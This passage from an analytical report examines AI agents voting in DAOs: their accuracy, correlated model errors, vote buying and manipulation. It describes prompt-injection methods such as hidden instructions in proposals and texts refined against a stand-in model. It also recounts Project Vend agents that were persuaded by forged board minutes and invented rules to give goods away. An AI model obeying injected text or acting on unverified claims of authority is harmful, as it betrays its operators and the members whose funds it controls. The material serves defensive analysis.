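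The opponents won partly because indifferent people effectively counted as votes against. Opponents of a proposal start with the same advantage in a DAO where 80% of members never vote.

### Votes with more than two options

Thresholds are designed for yes-or-no questions. With three or more options, there may be none that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose three equal groups of agents rank three projects as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the agents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the DAO votes on two projects at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the winner.

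Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule can produce a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings while also meeting three conditions. The group must prefer one option to another whenever every member does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member may always get their way. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner when at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one member always decides the outcome or someone will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

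Both results apply to software as much as to people. AgentCity's agents rank competing plans, for example, so some of them may gain by misreporting their preferences, and a program can test thousands of false rankings before it votes. The theorems don't show how often misreporting would help. They don't apply to yes-or-no votes by simple majority, and in the study by Pahari and colleagues, all but one of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain use yes-or-no votes. But the results then depend a great deal on who chooses which proposal comes up and when.

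### What changes when agents vote

If AI agents brought turnout close to 100%, a raider in the 600-seat example would need 301 seats instead of 101. The raid would then become unprofitable once seats cost about twice book value, rather than six times. These figures are calculated because all 28 incidents in the survey predate DAOs of AI voters such as Anons. Xia and colleagues reviewed 118 academic papers and found no general account of security for systems in which AI takes part in governance.

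The benefit depends on who runs the agents. Suppose one company operates 150 of the 600 agents on behalf of different owners. An attacker who gains control of the company's systems gets those 150 votes and needs to buy only 151 more, so a raid is profitable at seat prices up to about four times book value. If the company operates 301 agents, the attacker doesn't need to buy any seats.

Agents could watch at all hours for a late rush of votes like the one at Compound. But if the attacker's votes arrive in the last block before the deadline, even software has no time to respond. A DAO of agents would still need a rule that extends the vote, although an hour might be enough where people need two days.

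Speed also helps attackers. In 2023, the attacker of Synthetify, an inactive trading project, submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted on them. The attacker then submitted one with hidden code that took the project's funds, and it passed without opposition after seven days. An AI agent could write 200 such proposals in a day, and a person who took ten minutes to check each one would need more than 33 hours to check them all.

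A proposal threshold only partly limits how many proposals an attacker can keep open. If each proposal requires six seats and each account can have one open at a time, an attacker with 101 seats can divide them among 16 accounts and keep 16 proposals open. Feichtinger and colleagues describe another attack, in which the attacker waits until most members have voted, cancels the proposal, moves the voting power to a new account and starts again. Members who pay a transaction fee for every vote may eventually stop voting.

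ENS members have approved a plan that would let someone with too few votes to submit a proposal do so by putting down a bond, probably 1,000 ENS tokens. The proposer would lose the bond if the proposal failed and more opponents chose "Against with penalty" than plain "Against". This should discourage spam, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to win, because a successful proposer gets the bond back.

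Full turnout protects the treasury only if the agents also recognise a raid and vote against it. Suppose all 600 seats vote, but the attacker's description of the proposal misleads 40% of the other agents into supporting it. The attacker then needs only 101 seats, the same number as when 80% of the other agents did not vote.

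## How well AI agents vote

The standard for a good vote depends on the agent's role. An agent that represents somebody should vote as that person would, while an agent that votes in its own right should be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Researchers have instead mostly measured how often agents agree with past majorities, using records that are public and easy to check.

### From proposal to vote

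Most voting agents work in roughly the same way:

1. The operator's software notices a new proposal and puts its text into a prompt, together with the operator's instructions.
2. The software adds other documents, such as forum comments and similar past proposals.
3. The model writes out some reasoning and picks an option, usually in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. The software turns the answer into a transaction, signs it with the agent's key and sends it to the voting contract.

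The operator has the most influence, because it writes the instructions, chooses the documents and can change the answer before signing. The model's developer influences the third step through training, and a new version of the model could shift the votes of thousands of agents at once. The proposal's author writes the text that the model judges, and can also post in the forum where the software gets its documents. This makes prompt injection possible, but a persuasive pitch may be enough to win the agent's vote.

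Small changes to the instructions can change how an AI agent votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers gave a model a written profile of a voter and asked for that person's vote on a policy. One set of instructions told the model to act as the voter's delegate, and another told it to act as a trustee for the voter's long-term interests. The model's vote sometimes differed between the two for the same person and policy.

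### DAO-AI

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an AI voter, on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. About half of the proposals came from Balancer and Aura Finance. The voter used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with four data tools. These fetched the proposal and its voting record, rated the mood of the forum, tracked how the voting developed, and measured changes in the token's price and in the value of deposits.

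The prompt told the model to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and to treat a fall in price or deposits after a similar past proposal as a sign of failure. A DAO that funds art might want its agents to use a different test.

The AI voter picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. On average, 91% of voters, holding 91% of the voting power, had made the same choice as the AI. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the AI could stand in for an average voter.

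Most of these votes were easy to predict, though. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, with a median of 99%. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had 60% or less, the AI picked the winner only 54.2% of the time.

The AI's lead over human voters also depends on how it is calculated. Weighting the paper's results for each type of proposal by the number of proposals of that type puts people at about 88% and reduces the gap from 16 points to about four. On another of the paper's measures, average alignment is 91.2% for the AI and 90.8% for people.

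A likely explanation for the AI's high match rate is that most proposals ask for a change and most of them pass. On two-option proposals that called for a change, the AI matched 99.1% of outcomes, against 63.7% for those that didn't. It is less likely that the AI copied the running tally, which it could see, because without the tally or the discussion it still matched 91.7% of outcomes and changed its choice on only 134 proposals. GPT-4o mini's training data may also have covered some of the votes.

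An agent could agree with every past outcome and still have poor judgement, because the majority may have been wrong. Such an agent would have voted for the raids on Build Finance and Compound. This measure also counts every dissenter as mistaken, including those who were right.

Capponi and colleagues tried to test judgement directly by looking at price changes. For two-option proposals that called for a change, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the AI's choices and 45.7% of the DAOs' own choices. They take this as a sign that the AI's votes make economic sense. However, the AI and the DAOs made the same choice on 99% of these proposals, so the two figures could hardly differ. A price change over a few days is also a poor guide to whether a two-year grant was worth the money.

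### QOC DAO

Jansen and Verdot replace yes-or-no votes with scores. In their QOC (question, options, criteria) method, each criterion has a weight, and voters rate each option from 0 to 100 on every criterion. The option with the highest weighted total wins.

Whoever sets the weights for each criterion can decide a close vote before anyone has read the proposal. Suppose benefit has a weight of 60 and security a weight of 40. "Yes" scores 80 for benefit and 30 for security, so its total is 60 × 80 + 40 × 30 = 6,000. "No" scores 50 for benefit and 90 for security, so it wins with 6,600. If the weights were 70 and 30 instead, "Yes" would win by 6,500 to 6,200.

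The plan has three steps. In the first, people score the proposals. In the second, AI agents score each proposal from the viewpoints of different groups, such as users or experts, and people decide after seeing the result. In the third, the agents' total score becomes the decision, with no human review.

Jansen and Verdot tested the scoring on 102 proposals that PowerDAO had already voted on, 70 of which it had accepted. They ran three OpenAI models separately and weighted a wrongly accepted proposal ten times as heavily as a wrongly rejected one. The table compares the models with two fixed rules that need no AI.

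| Voter | Agreement with the DAO | Accepted, but the DAO rejected | Rejected, but the DAO accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 67% | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 8 | 38 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 3 | 46 | 76 |
| Always yes | 69% | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Always no | 31% | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Always voting yes would have matched the DAO's decisions more often than any of the models did. GPT-5 had the lowest cost of the three models, but always voting no would have had an even lower cost. GPT-5 may well have been right about some of the 46 proposals it rejected, because the test counts a vote as wrong whenever it differs from the DAO's decision. The test doesn't show whether a DAO should move to the final step.

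### Agents that vote for a person

A good vote is easier to define when an agent represents someone, because that person can say what they want. Several groups want to build such delegates, and the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has worked on them. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin suggested that people could have personal AI agents vote on their behalf. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent and letting them decide how much freedom it has and when to step in. She also worries that someone could manipulate the agents through the news they read, and suggests that citizens might choose their agents' sources.

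The best available figures on accuracy come from *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Fine-tuned models (models with extra training on a particular kind of data) correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 75% accuracy, an agent that casts 40 votes a year would get about ten wrong, and its owner would have to check all 40 to find them.

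Predictions seem more useful for estimating what a group wants. When fewer than 30% of people had stated their preferences, adding the models' predictions to the sample estimated the whole population's preferences more accurately than the sample alone. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

Some of the errors AI agents make when voting for people probably lean the same way. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for small shareholders, cites earlier findings that models can predict the answers of majority groups better than those of minorities, and that they can caricature both. More information about each person helped. Without it, members with unusual views would get the agents that represent them least accurately, although these members may have the most reason to want their own vote.

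Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* names "lack of differentiation" as one of the greatest limitations of AI voters. The company found that giving agents different instructions made them only subtly different, and that larger differences would require fine-tuning. The proposal does not report how often its agents vote as their users would.

Event Horizon's voting pool adds another distortion because it votes as a bloc. If the agents split 51% to 49%, the whole pool votes with the 51%. An agent in the minority may represent its user perfectly, but the user's share of the pool still counts for the other side. Event Horizon wants to adopt software that can split the pool's vote.

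Commenters on the Arbitrum forum also asked the DAO to split its voting power among several agent suppliers, so that no single company could capture the process. Event Horizon replied that other governance tools already have one leading supplier, which is true, but a company that casts votes has more power than one that displays them.

Owners may not be honest with their agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people strategically choose what to reveal to an AI proxy. A member who mildly dislikes a plan might tell the agent to oppose it fiercely to get a better compromise. Even a very accurate agent would then misrepresent what its owner wants, because it relies on what the owner said.

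### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for many voters instead of one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each voter is more likely than not to find it. If the voters are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

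The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a contract sends the money where the description says it does. Whether a DAO should prefer art to software is not such a question, because members can disagree about it without anyone being mistaken.

Independence matters just as much as accuracy. If 101 copies of an agent always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one copy. Most cases lie between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where. Let *v* be the variance of one vote (a measure of how much it varies) and *r* the correlation between any two votes. The average of *n* votes has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent votes has a variance of *v*/*k*, so the two are equal when

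*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

One can think of *k* as the effective number of votes. At a correlation *r* of 0.5, 100 voters count as about two. Adding more voters hardly helps, because *k* never exceeds 1/*r*.

The formula describes how much the result varies rather than how often it is right. According to *Odds Law* (2026), as the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the proposal is one each voter is more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose 80% of proposals are ordinary and each agent judges them correctly 70% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading and each agent judges them correctly only 20% of the time. Each agent's average accuracy is again 60%, but a majority vote of even a million agents would be right on only 80% of proposals.

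An attacker can make this worse by submitting only misleading proposals, which the majority will almost always get wrong.

### How many errors models share

A DAO that uses models from different companies may still not get independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A DAO that uses only the most accurate models may therefore get less independent votes.

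*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A panel of independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time.

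People also share errors, but less than AI agents do. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as roughly four to six independent votes on the same tasks. Human voters can lose this advantage if they rely on the same advice. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, supply most of the voting advice that large investors in American companies buy, and some investors follow it automatically.

Predicting whether a project will succeed is closer to what DAO voters do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This probably overstates how much bias they share, because two independent forecasters who both give a 60% chance to something that doesn't happen are both 60 points too high. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points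 on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Agents with that tendency would be too confident that projects will succeed.

Newer tests mostly agree with these results:

- In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges who checked product data counted as about 2.6 votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still did better than every individual judge.
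- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a more encouraging correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's test, at 0.60. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so a DAO would have to measure the correlation between its own agents on its own kind of proposal.

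### Order, wording and ways of counting

AI voters can favour an option because of where it appears. In another of Kohli's tests, the nine models compared two answers labelled A and B, and all nine leaned toward A even though the prompt warned against this bias. Some American states rotate candidates' names across ballot papers to counter the same bias in human voters. Software could easily shuffle the options for each agent.

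Shuffling the labels wouldn't make the agents' votes independent. When Kohli reworded the sentence task or reversed the order of its labels, the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2. When the models were asked to reason step by step, it dropped to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Counting the votes differently helped little. Kohli compared a simple majority with two alternatives: weighting votes by each model's accuracy, and a statistical method that estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of answers. Across four datasets, the two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority count couldn't identify which one.

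*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes checking the agents' arguments instead of counting their answers, so that a correct minority can win. In a DAO, though, an auditor that can overrule the majority has more power than any voter, and an attacker would need to fool only the auditor.

The same work warns of a "confabulation consensus", in which agents settle on the same wrong answer partly because they influence each other. In DAO-AI, seeing the discussion and the tally changed only 4% of the votes, so the majority had little influence there. Its influence could be stronger among agents that argue with each other before voting.

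Some disagreement among agents suggests that they are voting independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. If 20 agents nearly always vote unanimously, either the questions are very easy or the agents are not independent. In Kohli's test, unanimous panels were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

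### Rewarding agreement

The AI Treasury Council, a hackathon project whose agents include an optimist and a pessimist, has a rule that discourages disagreement. Its five regular agents all use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If their errors were as correlated as those of same-family judges in SynthAVE, the five would count as about 1.6 independent votes.

After each debate, the software raises the reputation of agents that voted with the consensus and lowers that of the dissenters, according to ETHGlobal. If the pessimist finds a flaw in a proposal and votes against it, but the other four agents approve it, the pessimist loses reputation for doing its job, even if the flaw later costs the DAO its money.

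Suppose instead that all five agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right about 84% of the time. Each agent votes with the majority about three times in four and loses reputation the other times. An agent that always correctly predicted the majority's choice and voted for it would never lose reputation, but it would contribute nothing. If four of the agents copied the fifth, all five would keep their reputation, but the council would be right only 70% of the time.

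The score doesn't retrain the model, so it may not affect the next vote. But the project presents reputation as a reason to trust an agent, and the score carries over from one DAO to another. The danger is that DAOs that choose agents with high scores will end up with the ones that agree most.

QOC DAO has a milder version of the same problem, because it may discount scores that are far from the average. If nine agents score a proposal 80 for security and the tenth scores it 5 after finding a hidden payment, the tenth score is three standard deviations below the average. The software could discard that score as an attempt at manipulation, even though it is the only one that takes the hidden payment into account.

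A DAO could instead score its agents on how projects turn out. This would reward an agent that correctly opposed a bad project, but only if the project went ahead. A rejected project has no results, so the DAO would never learn which agents had been right about it.

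## Manipulating the voters

An agent that judges honest proposals well can still misjudge one written to mislead it. Authors usually want their proposals to pass, and the agent has to read what they wrote to vote. In a DAO of people, the author must persuade many readers who react differently, but if hundreds of agents use the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on most of the others.

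Suppose 301 of the 600 seats in the earlier example vote through one model, and a misleading text has a 2% chance of changing an agent's vote. If the agents reacted independently, the text would change about six votes, which would rarely matter. If they all react alike, each text has a 2% chance of winning the attacker all 301 votes and the treasury. An attacker who tries 35 different texts would have a better than even chance of success.

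The attacker can also test a manipulation in private before using it. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack on AI systems that review scientific papers. The attacker hides text in a paper, gets a score from a stand-in for the real reviewer, and repeatedly rewrites the text to raise the score. Someone who knows which model a DAO's agents use could test a proposal the same way and submit only the version that worked.

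### Prompt injection

An AI model receives its operator's instructions and the proposal as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to obey the instructions and only evaluate the proposal, but the model doesn't always keep the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by putting orders in material the agent reads, such as the proposal, a forum comment or a linked web page. Alqithami lists data stored on the blockchain and the output of the agent's own tools as other possible sources of such orders. People may not see the orders if they are written in white text on a white page, but software can still extract them.

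Scientific peer review closely parallels voting, since the reviewer also scores a document written by an author with a stake in the result. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* of real submissions that contained hidden instructions, and a study in which such instructions raised acceptance scores to nearly 100% in susceptible models. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct.

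In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden text in papers raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. Each paper had four reviewers, so combining their scores wasn't enough protection. Ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an older Google model, rose by 4.26 points.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses data from a British experiment to test injection attacks on models that turn citizens' opinions into a consensus statement. The attacks worked best when opinion was closely divided. An attacker also needs the fewest agents to tip a DAO vote when the vote is close.

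*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. An operator who reads only an agent's stated reasons for a vote could therefore miss the attack.

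Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because the attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone writing a DAO proposal would usually know less about the agent's instructions, but would know that they need to trigger a yes vote.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, which makes the Opus models, published these figures, but the security firm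 Gray Swan designed the test.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A proposal's author can also lie about what it does. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied more than 10,000 DAO proposals that had passed a vote and been executed, comparing each description with what the code did. They identified 69 as malicious, involving over 500 ETH in total, and the projects have confirmed nine of these so far. Another 475 had careless mismatches.

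Agents could be better than people at catching proposals whose descriptions don't match their code. The researchers built a checker that simulates a proposal before the DAO executes it and lists every action the code takes. An AI model must then find the words in the description that justify each action. The checker caught 98.3% of mismatches, and about one warning in five was false. It also withstood about 80% of attacks by someone with partial knowledge of how it worked. But it can't catch a bad proposal that is described accurately.

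### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how an agent can fall for a false claim of authority. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let Claudius, an AI agent built on Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers in the company's chat system.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a staff vote on a name for Claudius's new manager, another AI agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now the elected chief executive. The project's supervisors had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had planned to appoint.

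In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which To Vima republished, describes how the first version failed. One reporter sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius to give products away for a day. Another told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero.

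Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The $80 limit evidently didn't prevent the PlayStation purchase, though the console costs several times that. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the console.

The second version used a newer model and had Seymour Cash as its manager. At first it refused to cut prices. Then a reporter produced a forged charter and forged board minutes. The charter made the staff's "fun, joy and excitement" part of the company's mission. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

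Anthropic's own shop improved in its second phase. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most useful changes. The manager, Seymour, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that the two agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

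Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, and the newspaper's version had fewer guardrails than the Claude models that customers use. The trial therefore probably overstates how easily a well-protected agent would fall for the same tricks.

Seymour lost its powers because two agents believed the forged minutes. The minutes would have had no effect on a DAO's smart contracts, which count only votes on the ledger. An organisation can prevent this kind of failure by making an officer's powers depend on votes or signatures that software checks. But an agent could still believe a forged security audit and vote for a harmful proposal, and the contract would count that vote.

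### When agents persuade each other

The forged minutes worked by persuasion rather than by injected instructions. Claudius knew that a board can suspend a manager, and it mistakenly believed that this board existed. Software can try to remove instructions from a proposal, but it has to leave in the arguments and factual claims, because the agent needs them to decide. The remedy for a false claim is to check it against a source that its author doesn't control.

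Agents can also mislead each other without meaning to. Seymour heard about the supposed board decision from its subordinate Claudius, who believed it. This is a single episode with two copies of one model, so we can't infer from it how often agents believe each other's mistakes.

Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues tested deliberate deception in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024). Groups of models debated questions with known answers over several rounds, while one member argued for a wrong answer. The groups became less accurate, and the size of the drop depended partly on how persuasive that member was. In a DAO that debates before voting, an attacker who controls one seat could therefore influence other members' votes as well as casting its own. Members could measure this influence by recording each agent's choice before and after the debate.

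### How well the defences work

Most before-and-after figures for defences come from agents that browse the web or operate a computer. The table combines results from Anthropic, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article.

| Agent | Attack | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
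| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Combination of known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | One attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The tests used different attacks, so the rows don't show which model is safest. But the safeguards were much less effective against an attacker who could keep trying. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

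These results may not carry over to voting. Safeguards can stop a browser agent from sending money to a stranger, because that isn't part of its task. But voting yes is a normal part of a voting agent's task, so no filter can detect manipulation from the vote alone.

Separating data from instructions is still useful. Alqithami recommends keeping trusted rules apart from everything else the agent reads, and having independent software check any risky action. One way to separate them is to have an agent without a signing key read the proposal and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the amount and the recipient. A second agent then votes based only on the form. The proposal's author can still corrupt an entry in the form, but has much less room to give the voting agent orders.

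Read-only access also limits the damage, because an agent that can't act can't send a payment, however badly the text misleads it. Labels that mark text as untrusted "are not enforcement", as 1F916 says of its own labels. An agent that votes, however, can't be entirely read-only. If the agent only advises a person how to vote, misleading text can still distort its advice, and a person who follows that advice will cast the vote the attacker wanted.

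Extra training has had mixed results. In *SafeReview*, training the reviewer against an attacker that kept adapting reduced the false acceptance rate by only 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points compared with a simpler defence, and the rate remained at 37% or more.

Using different models protects a DAO mainly against weak attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the others. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. Adding weaker models for variety may make a DAO easier to attack, because the attacker needs only a majority and can ignore the strongest model.

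Human review of large payments is a sensible last check, but people approved many of the 69 malicious proposals. A reviewer would probably do better with the output of a code checker than with the proposal's description alone. The size limit that triggers review should also apply to the total paid over a period, because an attacker could otherwise avoid review by splitting 100 ETH into 100 payments of 1 ETH.

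### Buying votes

An attacker can also pay for votes instead of deceiving the voters. A buyer normally has to trust the voter, who may take the money and vote the other way, but on a public ledger the buyer can look up the vote. A smart contract can also hold the payment and release it only to accounts that voted as agreed, so the two sides never need to meet.

Feichtinger and colleagues note that these contracts let someone buy votes without buying tokens or posting the collateral needed to borrow them. They also cite Vitalik Buterin's explanation of why holders may sell their votes cheaply. Suppose someone holds one of 600 seats, each worth 1 ETH, and an attacker wants to empty the treasury. The seat becomes worthless if the attack succeeds, but the holder's vote has only a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. Selling the vote therefore costs the holder 0.01 ETH on average, so an offer of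 0.02 ETH looks attractive. At 20% turnout, the attacker could buy the 101 votes it needs for about 2 ETH and take 600 ETH.

LobbyFi runs a market of this kind for votes in Arbitrum DAO. Token holders delegate their votes to it, and it sells them one election at a time. The Arbitrum Foundation reported in *DAO Discussion* that in 2025 a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the election of an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of what the tokens would have cost. Someone had earlier bought about 20.1 million votes on a different proposal for 0.0652 ETH.

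LobbyFi estimated that a committee seat was worth about 66 ETH in pay and bonuses over a year. In *OpCo*, its explanation of the sale, LobbyFi offered all the votes to a single candidate. A buyer could pay a fixed price of 5 ETH or join an auction, which the candidate with the largest pool of bids would win.

The purchase did not win the seat. LobbyFi publishes its sales, and some delegates responded to this one by voting strategically for other candidates. The candidate who received the bought votes said he hadn't asked for them and thought that disclosing the purchase had hurt his chances.

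Later that year, the security firm blockful bought votes for itself in the election of Arbitrum's Security Council, which can veto proposals and make emergency upgrades. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm called this a test and promised to resign if it won. The votes cost 1.4 ETH, according to a forum member. Delegates who had held back their votes then pushed blockful out of the top six, and it wasn't elected. One delegate, Entropy, accused the firm of creating the danger it wanted to study. blockful replied that it had warned the Arbitrum Foundation months earlier and had failed to get a grant to investigate.

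Both attempts were public, which gave delegates a chance to respond. A buyer who waited until the last minute, as the Golden Boys did at Compound, could deny them that chance. As one forum member complained, vote markets also weaken the protection of a snapshot, because LobbyFi can sell votes it held when the snapshot was taken. A buyer can therefore gain power during the vote while everyone else's is fixed.

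The Arbitrum Foundation disapproved of vote buying but left the decision to the DAO. It suggested leaving bought votes out of the count, or relying on the Security Council to veto technical upgrades that passed because of them. Most of the members who replied opposed a ban, mainly because they expected buyers to switch to private deals that nobody could trace.

About 98% of the votes LobbyFi controlled came from one wallet. The wallet's owner had a strong reason not to sell votes for a raid, since a crash in the token's price would cost far more than the sale would earn. LobbyFi also said it offered votes in the committee election only because the Foundation had already vetted the candidates. In a market with thousands of small sellers, each seller would have less reason to be careful. AI agents could make such a market practical, because an agent told to maximise its operator's income could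 sell its vote in every election without the operator having to think about it.

### The secret ballot

Until 1872, British voters announced their choices in public, and anyone could check them in printed poll books. A landlord or candidate who had paid for votes could see whether he had received them. The colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, and Britain followed with the Ballot Act of 1872. Voters could still take a bribe, but the buyer no longer had a reliable way to confirm the vote. Recording votes on a public ledger lets buyers check them again, and also lets buyers automate the payment.

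A secret ballot doesn't stop people from taking money not to vote. Gary Cox and J. Morgan Kousser's *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981) used newspaper reports from New York to compare bribery before and after the state adopted the secret ballot. Afterwards, parties relied more on paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home, because they could still see who turned up. Someone raiding a DAO could likewise pay opponents not to vote.

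A cryptographic system called MACI tries to reproduce the secret ballot on a blockchain. Voters encrypt their votes and can secretly replace their voting keys. A vote signed with an old key doesn't count, but outsiders can't tell it from a valid one, so someone selling their vote can show the buyer one that has no effect. The coordinator who decrypts the votes can still read them, so voters have to trust the coordinator not to sell the information. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes a system that would use MACI, let only people vote and give AI agents read-only access, but nobody has built it yet.

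Even a perfect secret ballot doesn't stop voters from handing over control of their votes in advance. The Arbitrum committee election hid individual votes, and the candidate said he couldn't verify that the bought votes had gone to him. LobbyFi could still sell them because it cast them itself, so the buyer had to trust only LobbyFi. An operator could also rent out an agent by letting the buyer write its instructions. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), by Philip Daian and colleagues, describes a vote-buying scheme in which secure hardware guarantees that sellers vote as agreed and hides the deal from outsiders.

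A person votes alone in a booth, but an operator can record everything its agent does. If the operator can prove how the agent voted, it can sell that proof. If the system hides the vote from the operator, the operator can't tell whether a prompt injection changed it or whether the agent followed its instructions. An owner who can't see what a delegate did also has little use for the right to overrule it.

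An operator could estimate how its agent voted by privately running a copy on the same proposal many times. If the copy votes no in 98 of 100 runs, the real agent probably voted no too, but the operator has no proof to sell. These runs wouldn't detect an attack that reached only the real agent, for example through a web page that later changed.

Legislatures face a similar choice, and they usually record their members' votes in public so that constituents can hold them to account. Public voting is probably also better for an agent that represents someone, even though it makes bribery easier. Secrecy does less harm when an agent holds a seat in its own right, because it has no constituents, but its operator still couldn't check how it voted.

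## The common treasury and how payments are stopped

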